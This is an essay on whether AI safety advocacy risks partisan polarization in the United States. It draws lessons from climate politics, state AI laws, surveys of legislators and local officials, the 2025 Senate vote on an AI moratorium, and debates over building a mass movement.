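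In *Institutionalizing Delay* (2014), Brulle identified 91 organizations that opposed action on climate change and found that their combined income averaged a little over $900 million a year between 2003 and 2010. Many of them were general conservative think tanks that also worked on taxes, schools and health care, and their accounts don't show how much went to climate work. It is therefore a mistake to quote the total as the amount spent on climate denial, as people often do.

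Skeptical publications from think tanks were rare until 1996 and 1997, just before voters began to divide, so the timing fits reasonably well with the idea that think tanks contributed to the divide. However, AI Impacts cannot tell whether the think tanks were leading Republican politicians or following them. The Global Climate Coalition disbanded in 2001 and the mainstream press stopped balancing scientists against skeptics a few years later, but the partisan gap kept growing. Other funded groups were still active, and by then Republican politicians had electoral reasons to oppose climate policy.

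Industry money and party cues are compatible explanations, since companies can fund arguments that politicians then repeat. But industry money doesn't explain why opinion divided along party lines. Fossil fuel companies had not strongly favored Republicans before the 1990s, although oil production was concentrated in Republican-leaning states.

### Dislike of the remedies

Perhaps Republicans denied the problem because they disliked the solutions. The psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay call this "solution aversion". In an experiment described in Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), people read that temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century and then evaluated a solution. When the solution was a carbon tax or another form of regulation, 22% of Republicans agreed that temperatures would rise at least that much. When it relied on the free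 market, for example through new green technology, 55% agreed. Democrats' beliefs were the same either way.

Similarly, liberals who favored gun control were more likely to play down the frequency of violent break-ins if the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

A 33-point difference is very large for such a small change in wording and calls for some caution. The three experiments had between 120 and 188 participants each, so only a few dozen Republicans can have seen each remedy.

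Solution aversion also can't explain the timing of Republicans' turn to skepticism, though it can explain why they were the ones who turned. In September 1997, 84% of strong Republicans in the Krosnick survey wanted the government to limit air pollution by businesses, and 80% still did after the Kyoto debate. These respondents were not hostile to regulation as such, and neither were the Republican senators who had voted for the ozone treaty.

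Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) attribute opposition to climate policies more to which party proposes them than to the policies themselves. In national surveys in 2014 and 2016, which asked a more general question than Gallup's, they found that most Republicans believed in climate change. Their experiment and interviews with four former members of Congress suggested that both voters and politicians support policies because their own party proposes them. But a policy's content still matters. In the 2024 survey by Resources for the Future, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans supported tax breaks to help power companies clean up coal, while 50% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans supported higher gasoline taxes.

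Climate change may not be a special case, although all these accounts treat it as one. *A Cooling Climate for Change* (2013) found similar party divisions over air pollution and the loss of tropical rainforests, even though neither issue had a treaty comparable to the Kyoto Protocol or an advocate comparable to Al Gore. Some of the party gap on climate change is therefore probably part of a wider divide over the environment.

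### Did a mass movement cause the division?

The most important question for the argument about AI safety is whether climate activists polarized the public by marching. If they did, the partisan gap should have widened when they marched. Resources for the Future asked in every survey whether the world has been warming and whether humans are at least partly responsible. The table shows the average gap on those two questions alongside the main American protests and the actions of party leaders.

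| Period | Average gap | Climate protests | Party leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–98 | 8 points | No large national protests | Clinton and Gore promote Kyoto; Republicans attack it |
| 1999–2011 | Rises to 30 | About 1,400 local rallies on one day (2007); worldwide day of action (2009); sit-ins against the Keystone XL oil pipeline (2011) | Bush rejects Kyoto (2001); Gore's film (2006); cap and trade fails (2010) |
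| 2012–20 | 24 to 28 | Marches of hundreds of thousands in New York (2014) and Washington (2017); school strikes (2019) | Obama limits power-plant emissions (2015); Trump announces exit from the Paris climate agreement (2017) |

Most of the partisan gap had opened before the biggest protests, and the average gap was fairly stable while they were going on. Gallup's figures already showed a clear gap by 2008, so the mass protests of 2014 can't have caused it.

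Activists may still have contributed to the divide. On Gallup's question, the parties moved further apart after 2008, and Gizmodo's *Americans' Views on Global Warming Are a Hot Mess* reported a growing gap in Gallup's 2018 poll. On a broader set of seven questions, Resources for the Future found that the gap grew from 15 to 31 points between 2007 and 2013. That period included the first national climate rallies, but also the cap-and-trade bill, Obama's election and the rise of the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement against taxes and federal spending. We can't tell from the dates alone how much each contributed.

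A mass movement evidently doesn't have to produce a division on the American scale. Britain and Germany had very large school strikes over climate change in 2019, but Tesler found that the United States was the only nation where political interest predicted both conservatives' skepticism and liberals' belief. AI Impacts adds that environmentalism isn't partisan even in France and South Korea, where party conflict is fierce. Agreement between parties may not last, however. Britain's Conservatives, long a standard example of a right-wing party that backed climate policy, promised in October 2025 to repeal the country's main climate law.

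The American environmental movement had large membership groups long before there were climate marches. *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, a summary of the research behind AI Impacts' history, faults these groups for neglecting Republicans who were still receptive in the 1980s and early 1990s. It's hard to know whether reaching out to those Republicans would have prevented the split. But if the criticism is right, the damage came from testimony at hearings, work with friendly legislators and endorsements by professional organizations. Insiders do all of these things, so AI safety advocates could repeat the mistake without holding rallies.

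In *Naming the Problem* (2013), the political scientist Theda Skocpol drew nearly the opposite lesson from the cap-and-trade bill. She argued that environmental groups had relied on bargaining with large corporations in Washington and had no organized voters across the country to counter the Tea Party. High unemployment and objections from coal-state Democrats would have made the bill hard to pass in any case.

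### Was polarization what stopped climate policy?

Participants in forum debates about AI safety have objected to comparing it to climate change. They point out that climate change is much less partisan in most other countries than in the United States, and that those countries have often failed to do enough about it too. The larger obstacles may be cost, the difficulty of carrying out policies and the temptation to let other countries make the sacrifices.

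American history gives this objection some support. The energy tax failed in 1993, when Democrats controlled both chambers of Congress and Democratic and Republican voters were not far apart. In 1997, just before the gap between those voters began to open, senators of both parties voted 95–0 against the kind of treaty that climate advocates wanted. In 2009 and 2010, Democrats had close to 60 Senate seats, but some of their own senators were among the obstacles to climate legislation.

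Polarization has done most of its harm since then. It has made Republican votes for a major climate law very hard to get, and Insurance Journal notes how quickly Trump's second administration reversed the policies of earlier ones. Republican politicians also have little to fear from their own voters if they oppose climate policy. In the 2024 survey by Resources for the Future, global warming was extremely important to 37% of Democrats and 5% of Republicans. Another participant in the forum debate argued that climate policy could survive polarization partly because the technical problem turned out to be easier than people had feared. That point is worse for AI safety, because advocates will depend on government much more if making advanced AI safe turns out to be expensive.

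### What AI shares with climate change

Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, lists several resemblances. Both debates feature points of no return, prophets of doom and large companies with commercial reasons to press ahead. In both, Dahlgren suspects, political will is scarcer than technical solutions. Several features that mattered in the climate story are also present:

- **Costly regulation.** Strict rules on AI could delay products worth billions of dollars, and many Republicans distrust federal regulators whatever the subject.
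- **A wealthy industry.** AI companies can pay for lobbyists, advertisements and friendly research, as oil companies did.
- **Technical evidence.** Tests of AI models are as hard for voters to judge as climate models were.
- **Foreign competitors.** Senators rejected in advance a treaty that would bind the United States and leave China free to pollute. An agreement that slowed American AI companies and not Chinese ones would meet the same complaint.

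Republican and Democratic voters are fairly close together on AI safety, as they were on climate change in 1997. Their agreement in today's polls is therefore weak evidence that they will still agree in ten years.

The differences between climate change and AI safety are at least as important as the similarities. Cutting emissions meant changing how everyone heats a home or drives to work. Even during the Kyoto campaign, the share of Americans willing to pay higher utility bills for cleaner air fell from 77% to 72%. Rules on testing the most powerful AI models would apply directly to a handful of companies, and many voters already blame data centers for raising their bills. AI safety rules should therefore provoke less solution aversion, though that may change if someone proposes halting AI development altogether.

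Climate scientists had temperature records and a broad consensus, so opponents had to work hard to make the science look unsettled. AI researchers disagree openly about how likely AI is to escape human control, so opponents of AI regulation can quote real experts. On the other hand, people use AI every day, which should make them less dependent on party cues.

Finally, the AI industry has been much more willing to admit the danger. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Global Climate Coalition would probably not have issued anything similar. But signing a statement required little sacrifice from these companies, and oil and manufacturing companies formed the coalition only when governments had begun to take climate policy seriously.

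## How the content of AI policy divides the parties

In 2021 Colorado's legislature passed a law against discrimination by insurers' algorithms. Democrats voted for it and Republicans against. A year later it passed limits on facial recognition by public agencies, and half of the Republican senators voted in favor. The people who testified on the two bills were mainly lobbyists, advocacy groups and academics. A bill's content can therefore lead the parties to give opposing cues, the third premise of the worry, before any mass movement exists.

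In 2026, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, compared these laws with three from Idaho and Illinois. They describe four triggers that can set off a partisan reaction to a new issue:

- the problem that supporters say they are solving
- the policy tool they choose, such as a disclosure rule or a ban
- the stakeholders who speak for and against the proposal
- the existing policy area to which the proposal becomes attached, such as policing or consumer protection

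Solution aversion involves only the policy tool. The other triggers can divide the parties even when the remedy is mild.

### What state legislators wanted

Jacobson and colleagues emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021. Only 129 offices replied, about 2%, though they came from 44 states. About 65% of the respondents were Republicans, compared with 54% of all state legislators.

Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers to general questions. 65% of respondents said it was better to start regulating AI now, rather than that it was too soon, with no significant difference between the parties. AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern for 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans.

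The parties disagreed about what form AI regulation should take. Among Democrats, 67% chose formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Another 53% of Republicans wanted governments to monitor AI and offer incentives without formally regulating it, and 8% preferred to let companies regulate themselves. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely to support giving government more capacity and expertise on AI. A legislator who wants to "start regulating now" may therefore mean a law that many colleagues would hardly call regulation.

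When ranking seven groups that policymakers should hear from, Republicans also placed private companies much higher than Democrats did. But on ethical and social questions about AI, legislators from both parties ranked academics second on average.

Legislators' views of AI's risks varied widely by policy area. In policing, 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. For autonomous weapons, the figures were 65% and 29%. The parties nearly agreed about self-driving cars, at 28% and 31%, and about the algorithms that recommend news and products, at 53% and 48%. Perhaps legislators applied their existing views of the police and the military, but had no comparable party position on cars.

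The sample contained only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. With groups that small, a gap on the question about regulating now would need to be roughly 18 points to be statistically significant. The survey is decent evidence that the parties disagreed about formal regulation, where the gap was 29 points, but much weaker evidence that they agreed about anything.

### Five votes in three states

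| Law | Main requirement | Who had to comply | Republican votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Open the workings of software that assesses defendants | Courts and software suppliers | None against |
| Illinois, 2019 | Get applicants' consent before AI analyzes their video interviews | Employers | None against in the Senate |
| Illinois, 2021 | Report the race and ethnicity of applicants | Employers | A small group against |
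| Colorado, 2021 | Test algorithms for unfair discrimination | Insurers | Against, on party lines |
| Colorado, 2022 | Limit facial recognition | Public agencies and schools | Divided |

Idaho's law covers software that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit more crimes. Judges can use these estimates when deciding whom to release before trial. KTVB's *Bipartisan bill seeks to prevent racial bias in criminal risk-assessment* reported that the bill had one sponsor from each party. The Republican sponsor, Greg Chaney, said in Law360's *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency* that his first version would have required proof that the tools were not biased against protected groups before courts used them. It would also have ended their trade-secret protection.

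The bias requirement met objections in committee. One representative denied that such bias existed. A representative of the state's criminal defense lawyers argued that cash bail was the real source of unfairness and called the bill a "solution in search of a problem". There were also doubts about whether anyone could show a tool to be free of bias. After the bill narrowly passed the committee, Chaney replaced the requirement with a rule that all such tools "shall be transparent", in the words of the Idaho Legislature's *House Amendment to H.B. No. 118* (2019). The Senate passed the new version 33–0 and the House 60–0, according to *ID H0118* (2019) on the bill-tracking site LegiScan.

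EPIC's *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019) explains that the final law still opened the data and records behind the tools to the public and let defendants review the calculations behind their own scores. But to win unanimous support, Chaney gave up one of the two main parts of his bill, the requirement that a tool be shown to be fair before a court relied on it.

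He also had help from companies that insure bail, which lose business when courts use software to release more defendants without bail. The head of their trade group, the American Bail Coalition, helped draft and amend the bill and testified for it. This meant that Republican legislators, who tend to listen to business, heard from an industry that wanted regulation.

Illinois legislators returned to the same subject with a more demanding rule. The 2019 law required employers to tell applicants that AI might analyze their video interviews, explain how it worked and obtain their consent. All its sponsors were Democrats, but the Senate passed it 58–0, with 19 Republicans in favor, according to LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2019). In some experiments on party cues, people turned against a policy because the other party had endorsed it. Democratic sponsorship alone did not turn any Republican senator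 against this bill, perhaps because the rule was light and two witnesses from the Chamber of Commerce had registered support.

In 2021 Illinois Democrats proposed a bill requiring employers that relied solely on AI to choose people for in-person interviews to report the race and ethnicity of applicants, interviewees and hires. A state department would then check the reports for signs of racial bias. The bill imposed no fee, certification or penalty, and one Republican defended it as "dipping our toe in the water". Other legislators thought the reports would burden small businesses. Jacobson and colleagues call the result an emerging partisan divide, but the divide was small, with votes of 112–5 in the House and 43–11 in the Senate (LegiScan, *IL HB0053*, 2021).

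The Colorado insurance bill divided the parties from the start. Insurers would have to run "stress tests" on their data systems and report to a state agency, and the bill cleared its first committee 4–3 on party lines (Nieberg, 2021). All 25 sponsors were Democrats, and the final votes were 41–23 in the House and 19–13 in the Senate (LegiScan, *CO SB169*, 2021). Legislators argued about how much racial bias existed in insurance and whether the market or the government should correct it. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported the bill, while ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or asked for drastic changes, and no academics testified.

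All six academics who testified on the facial recognition bill in 2022 supported it. Only two witnesses opposed it, one from a security industry association and one from Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition software. Likely users disagreed. The police chiefs' association wanted a pause in purchases, while the head of an information-sharing group argued that the tools could improve public safety. The Colorado General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Facial Recognition* (2022) explains that the law made public agencies give notice before adopting the technology and temporarily barred public schools from signing new contracts for it. Democratic senators voted 21–0 in favor and Republicans split 7–7, according to LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2022). Some of the Republicans who supported it had vocally opposed the insurance bill.

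No single factor explains all five votes. The facial recognition limits were stricter than the insurance law, which relied on companies to test themselves, but Republicans did not dislike them more, so strictness did not decide the matter. Racial bias came up in both Colorado debates, but it dominated the insurance debate and was only one of several concerns in the other.

Another explanation is that Republicans object less to restricting government than to restricting business. The Idaho law and the facial recognition law mostly limited what public bodies could do, whereas Colorado's insurance law placed duties on private companies. Most AI safety proposals would also place duties on companies, so the fight over the insurance law is probably a better guide to how Republicans would respond to them than the more favorable 2022 vote. Still, the first Illinois law shows that Republicans will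 accept rules for business if the rules are light and businesses don't object.

### Choosing which argument to join

Jacobson and colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for the effort to place a new issue in whichever policy area offers the best chance of success. In political science, a subsystem is a policy area, such as education or criminal justice, with its own experts, lobbyists, favored remedies and old disputes. Subsystem shopping resembles "venue shopping", in which advocates choose the institution that will decide, such as a court instead of a legislature. But subsystem shopping can happen within one legislature, because it changes which subject the members think they are voting on.

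In Idaho, a witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes. Legislators who had resisted a bill about criminal defendants became more interested when it seemed to be about government software that nobody could check. Supporters of the Colorado bill combined limits for schools with limits for the police, so the debate covered more than policing.

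The tactic works best while an issue is new. Until the question is settled, a sponsor can present a proposal on AI in hiring as a matter of labor law, civil rights or privacy. Once legislators have spent several years fighting about it as a civil rights matter, the sponsor can't easily persuade them that it is about privacy. Opponents can use the tactic too. A company that dislikes a safety rule has good reason to present it as censorship or government overreach.

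### Agreement that may not last

The 2019 Illinois vote may have been a pseudo-consensus. Democrats could support the bill as a first step, or because they expected anything tougher to fail. Republicans could support it because it placed little burden on employers and implied that the state approved of AI in hiring. Representative Flowers, a Democrat, warned that notifying applicants might do nothing about racial discrimination while giving employers cover to use the software.

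Proposing a stronger measure tests whether a consensus is real. Illinois did so two years later, and most of the agreement survived. But the new measure, a reporting rule without penalties, was only slightly stronger, so the vote for it is weak evidence of how the same legislators would have treated a ban on biased software.

Jacobson and colleagues studied only laws that passed, so their study leaves out bills that partisan conflict blocked. Colorado's insurance bill became law because Democrats controlled the legislature. Under divided control, it would probably have failed and been left out of the study, and the remaining cases would have made AI policy look more bipartisan than it was. All of the evidence also predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and none of the five laws dealt with catastrophic risks or loss of control.

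*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) is a larger survey that gives a partial check on the later period. It covered 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in 2022 and another 504 in 2023. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. The gap fell from 32 points to 16 in a year when AI received far more public attention.

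That counts against the idea that attention always polarizes an issue. It fits the view that attention polarizes mainly when party leaders give conflicting cues, since the second survey came months before Biden's executive order. However, the narrowing could be due to chance, because the difference between the parties' shifts was not statistically significant and the two surveys questioned different people. Most of the officials also thought they were unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, so they risked little by favoring regulation.

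Like the state legislators, local officials from the two parties differed more over policies than over what AI would do. Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations about most risks and benefits, but Democrats were more supportive of nearly every policy. Stricter data privacy rules, which 80% of officials favored, were a rare exception.

### Adding a second cause

If AI policy already contains partisan triggers, advocates can deepen the divide by adding more. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* imagines an astronomer who discovers that an asteroid may hit the Earth and then keeps posting about zoning reform. Listeners would wonder how seriously she took the asteroid. The essay accepts that AI safety is political, since its supporters want licensing, liability and treaties. It objects to what it calls "hobby politics", such as public opinions on immigration, feminism or the Middle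 East, which put off people who might otherwise have agreed about AI.

The essay proposes that AI safety organizations take no position on unrelated issues, that their most public figures keep their views on other causes private, and that the field cultivate champions in both parties. It supports this advice with the history of climate politics, claiming that activists who took up many other causes confirmed Republicans' suspicion that climate action was part of a left-wing agenda. That may be true, but the essay offers no evidence that Republicans changed their minds for this reason, and other explanations for the split have better support.

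In a survey by Hatz and colleagues, officials rated possible responses to AI on a five-point scale. After adjustment for characteristics such as education and gender, Democrats rated rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair about 0.6 points higher than Republicans did. The difference was about 1.3 points for higher corporate taxes and 1.7 for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. A campaign that combined AI safety with either demand would tie it to a much more partisan policy.

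Whether a provision on another issue is worth adding to an AI bill depends on whose votes it wins and loses. Suppose 62 senators, 12 of them Republicans, would vote for a bill on testing AI models. Its sponsors then add a corporate tax increase to please their allies. If this wins over three hesitant Democrats but drives away eight Republicans, the bill has 57 votes, short of the 60 it needs. The same bargain might make sense in a state legislature where Democrats have a secure majority.

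*We are fighting a shared battle* argues that people who disagree about the dangers of AI should still work together, because the actions needed to prevent extinction and those needed to prevent more ordinary harms are broadly similar. A parent worried about chatbots, a worker worried about layoffs and a researcher worried about loss of control may all want the government to restrain the same companies, but few people will join a campaign that ignores the harm they care about.

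This reply is compatible with much of the advice against a second cause, because zoning and feminism are not harms from AI. Advocates can also add allies without adding demands. A union could support a testing bill because its members distrust AI companies, even if the bill didn't mention jobs. Some Republicans would still react badly to the union, whatever the bill contained. And if the movement depended on its allies, they could later press it to adopt their demands.

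In 2025 a cross-party alliance helped defeat a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht, in *The Flood*, describes it as almost impossibly broad, stretching from committed Democrats to the Trump-supporting right. He thinks it is very good at mobilizing against weak regulation but agrees less about what to put in place. Members of such a group can vote against a proposal for different reasons, but they need much more agreement to write a bill.

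One reader of the "second cause" essay replied that AI safety should join the left, which already distrusts AI companies. The author answered that much of the left thinks AI doesn't work, and so rejects the premise that it will transform the world. The author added that the cause needs Republicans while they hold power. *The current AI strategic landscape* suggests a looser arrangement, in which left-wing and right-wing groups support each other's work without coordinating it or pretending to share the same politics. The groups wouldn't have to agree on a list of demands, but opponents could still attack the whole cause by quoting its least popular group.

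Even if an AI safety group avoids every unrelated cause, its main proposal could still divide the parties. The essay acknowledges that regulating technology companies already sounds left-wing and that beating China sounds right-wing.

### The triggers in a testing bill

A bill could require companies to test their most powerful models for dangerous abilities before release. Based on a rough forecast from state-level evidence, how the parties split over it would depend heavily on which policy tool it used.

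| Version of the bill | Nearest evidence | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Companies disclose what tests they ran | Unanimous votes for transparency in Idaho and notice in Illinois | Broad support |
| Companies must run tests and report the results | 45% of legislators backed required risk assessments, with no clear party gap | Support from both parties, but less secure |
| A government agency runs the tests or must approve each release | Gaps of 31 points on government capacity and 29 on formal regulation | Parties divided |

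The middle row needs some caution because legislators could tick as many types of law as they liked, and more than half left risk assessments unticked. Colorado's law also required insurers to test their own systems, and Republicans opposed it anyway. In 2026, Illinois voted almost unanimously to require plans against catastrophic risks, with outside audits. That is a more encouraging precedent because the duties fell on AI developers themselves, though they did not need the state's approval before a release.

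Whether the bill divides the parties would also depend on how it defines danger. Neither party has a long-standing position on whether an AI model should help someone make a biological weapon. If the tests also covered racial bias or misinformation, Republicans could fight the bill as they fought the insurance law, or call it censorship. Democrats would probably react the same way to a test for bias against conservatives. Leaving these subjects out would make the bill easier to pass, but some people would lose protections they had good reason to want, as defendants did in Idaho.

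The failed requirement in Idaho's first bill was to prove that a tool was free of bias, and opponents could reasonably ask what would count as proof. A bill that required companies to prove a model safe would face the same question. A bill that named particular tests and required companies to publish the results would be easier to defend, though passing the tests would not guarantee safety.

Businesses that buy AI might be the most useful stakeholders. In Colorado, the insurers that used the algorithms united against regulation, which gave Republicans a familiar industry to defend. Banks and hospitals that depend on AI models may want developers to find dangerous faults before release, in which case Republicans would hear from businesses on both sides. Academic witnesses could also help, but AI researchers disagree openly about the largest risks, whereas all six academic witnesses in Colorado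 in 2022 agreed.

Finally, the sponsors would have to choose a policy area. National security might appeal to Republicans, but Democratic legislators were far more worried than Republicans about autonomous weapons and might distrust a testing program run by the military. Consumer protection would divide the parties along the same lines as insurance did. Product safety looks more promising because the parties agreed closely about self-driving cars. It would also let sponsors compare an AI model to a car, which must meet safety standards before it goes on sale.

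## What a mass movement changes

A bill's content can divide the parties even without a mass movement. Nobody can yet measure directly what a movement would add, because AI safety's public following is tiny. In March 2026, a San Francisco rally called Stop the AI Race drew between a few dozen and a couple hundred people, according to Transformer. Opposition to the AI industry's data centers is far larger. Spotlight PA (2026) reported in June that more than 800 groups in 49 states were fighting about 1,500 planned sites.

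### Demands, results and capture

In September 2025, Leicht argued against building a movement. He says people join a movement for a broad idea and a specific demand, then judge it by whether it wins the demand, but in AI safety the right demand keeps changing. A movement might naturally have called for a pause once models reached the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, or for rules on any model that took more than 10^25 calculations to train. Leicht considered both unworkable by 2025. Experts can drop an outdated proposal quickly, but activists who have marched for it may feel betrayed. His example is the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives behind one policy, and nobody managed to rally them behind another cause.

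This objection is strong against a movement that demands a technical threshold, but weaker if the demand is about who decides whether a model is released. If a movement demands that no company release a powerful model without a public agency's approval, the agency can revise its tests as the technology changes. PauseAI's basic demand, a pause in developing the most advanced AI, has also stayed the same through several generations of models.

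But durable demands like these also divide the parties. State legislators split by party over formal regulation and government capacity, while disclosure rules passed easily in Idaho and Illinois. Leicht thinks demands as modest as transparency can't rally a crowd. If he is right, a movement would push AI safety toward its most partisan proposals.

He also doubts that a movement could tell whether it was succeeding. Road safety campaigners can count deaths, so they can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits without losing their sense of purpose, but nobody can see whether the risk of an AI catastrophe is falling. Some apparent victories may even be setbacks, as when companies stop releasing their most advanced models but keep using them internally.

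Campaigners against nuclear war had the same difficulty, and they counted treaties and warheads instead. AI safety campaigners could count laws and outside audits. But a legislature can satisfy a public that wants "AI regulation" with a popular law that does little for safety, and the movement would count that law as a win.

Leicht also worries that people focused on jobs, the environment and inequality could take over a movement that AI safety advocates had started, because those issues attract more people than loss of control does. Supporters of a movement concede much of this. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that the protests that matter will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers. He thinks these problems share a cause, which is that unaccountable companies have too much power. The article also cites a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic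 in which existential risk came last among people's concerns about AI in every demographic group. AI safety advocates would therefore be junior partners in almost any mass coalition.

Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer that the climate movement's many factions hold together because they all want to limit warming. She wondered whether AI's critics could ever agree on a comparable goal.

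Capture could also widen the partisan gap. A movement full of people who fear for their jobs might well demand a universal basic income, which divided local officials by party far more than safety rules did.

Leicht would rather see many narrow groups, each speaking for its own members. He praises Encode, a youth organization that has worked on legislation against child sexual abuse material. Narrow groups have less room to stray from their purpose, and a scandal in one would do less damage to the others.

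### Astroturfing and the 99–1 vote

A politician who hears from 5,000 angry people is less interested in their votes than in the millions who may feel the same way. Leicht argues that if donors recruited the 5,000, their complaints are no longer good evidence of what the millions think. Politicians might then also dismiss people who would have complained without being recruited. He thinks AI safety already had genuine public support and could lose it by trying to manufacture more.

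His main evidence is the Senate's 99–1 vote on July 1, 2025, to remove a provision limiting state AI regulation from Trump's tax and spending bill. Republicans had put the provision in the bill as a 10-year ban, which the House passed. The Senate version would have withheld certain federal funds from states that kept regulating.

The campaign against the AI moratorium was broad. According to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, 260 state lawmakers, half of them Republicans, asked Congress to drop it. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) lists attorneys general from both parties, labor unions, religious organizations and more than 100 consumer and children's groups. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* reports that 17 Republican governors signed a letter of protest. The conservative activist Mike Davis went on Steve Bannon's show and urged viewers to call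 their senators.

Yet the margin exaggerates opposition to the ban. Ted Cruz, the Republican who had led the effort for the ban, voted to remove it once he had lost. A day earlier, he and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had been close to a compromise that would have cut the ban to five years and exempted some laws protecting children and artists. Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

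Republicans held 53 seats and the bill needed only a simple majority, so four Republicans could remove the ban by joining all 47 senators on the Democratic side. Woolf names Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson as rebels, and Blackburn was the fourth. The vote is good evidence that a few determined Republicans had strong backing outside Congress, but it doesn't show that all 99 senators who voted to remove the ban cared about the issue.

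Much of the campaign was organic in the sense that matters to Leicht. Staffed organizations and state officials did a lot of the work, but most had existed long before the dispute and had their own members or voters. AI safety advocates took part but did not lead, and Leicht notes that PauseAI contributed far less than Bannon and his allies. Cruz tried to discredit the opposition by blaming China and "radical left-wing groups", but that charge was hard to press because Trump's own former press secretary, Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, had organized the governors' letter.

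However, avoiding a mass movement doesn't prevent such charges. Alex Bores, a New York legislator with an AI safety bill, had no mass movement behind him. Yet *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) reported that the spokesman for an AI industry political fund had portrayed him as a tool of the effective altruism movement.

The vote is also weak evidence of what Republicans would do if their leader took a clear position. Trump never said anything specific in public about the ban, according to Axios (2025). Davis told the Associated Press that he had texted Trump advising him to stay neutral. Republican voters and senators were therefore hearing conflicting cues from within their party, and party cues should be weakest when they conflict.

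The vote is even weaker evidence of support for AI safety. Opponents of the ban talked about children, artists, states' rights and large technology companies, and hardly anyone mentioned catastrophic risk. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene came closest when she warned that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in 10 years. Adam Thierer, who first proposed the ban, said in Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) that hostility to Big Tech had made the difference. Still, whatever the reasons, the result left states free to pass safety laws.

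### Radical activists and moderate experts

Leicht's last objection is that most people know nothing about AI safety, so they may judge the whole field, including the experts who advise governments, by its most visible activists. He accepts that radicals often help moderates when the public can tell them apart. He doubts the public could tell them apart here, because the same donors might be funding both.

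The best evidence that radicals can help comes from experiments. In the first experiment in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022), 1,116 people read about two animal rights groups. Some read that one group held peaceful marches, while others read that it blocked traffic, doused delivery trucks in blood and in some cases advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of the other group, which was moderate. Average support for the moderate group, on a seven-point scale, was 5.01 among people who had read about peaceful marchers and 5.25 among those who had read about radicals. In a second experiment, with 1,656 people and two climate groups, radical tactics by one group raised support for the moderate group from 69 to 73 out of 100.

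These gains are small, and the radicals lost support. In the first experiment, radical tactics lowered support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop about four times as large as the moderates' gain. But the radicals did not reduce support for climate policies or animal welfare generally, and the effect on moderates was the same among Republicans as among Democrats.

Only the radical group's tactics consistently affected support for the moderates. When the radical group in the second experiment demanded an end to all fossil fuels within a year, that support hardly changed. PauseAI combines a radical demand with lawful tactics, so on this evidence it should do moderate experts little harm or good.

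Other studies are less encouraging. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* found in three experiments that extreme tactics lowered support for the cause itself. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, tested reactions to a British campaign over university catering (485 participants) and an American campaign against fracking (455 participants). Radicals increased support for moderates in the British case, but in the American case the only effect was to reduce support for the radicals themselves.

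The experiments also leave out opponents. Participants read about two separate organizations within minutes of each other, which makes the contrast easy to see. Simpson and colleagues warn that the benefit could shrink or reverse if a movement's opponents convinced people that the groups were really one. Leicht expects AI companies and their allies to try to do this.

Moderates can respond to radical statements by distancing themselves from the people who make them. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, parted ways with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, a little over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI development down. The episode shows that an organization can cut ties quickly, but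 also that an expert group can easily become linked to damaging statements when it starts to address the public.

### The case for a movement

Supporters reply that insiders are already losing. An expert can explain a risk to a senator but can't threaten the senator's seat. Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by AI executives and investors, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. McCoy argues that AI safety can't match the industry's money unless it allies with groups that have power of their own.

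In forum debates, supporters of a mass movement often cite SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, as evidence that moderation achieves little. The bill applied only to very large or expensive models and required their developers to publish safety plans, undergo yearly audits and be able to shut a model down. Leading AI companies fought it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. But the legislature did pass it, and in 2026 Illinois legislators voted almost unanimously for a similar bill. This suggests that moderate bills can pass, though Newsom might have hesitated to veto SB 1047 if he had had more to fear from voters.

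A better argument is that public anger about AI exists whether or not safety advocates organize it. Transformer cites an NBC News poll in which voters viewed AI less favorably overall than ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. McCoy expects Congress to act on AI regardless, and expects the groups that show up to shape the law. If so, a mass movement may form even if AI safety advocates stay out of it. Leicht's warning about capture would then be somewhat weaker, since safety advocates would be joining a movement that other people already lead.

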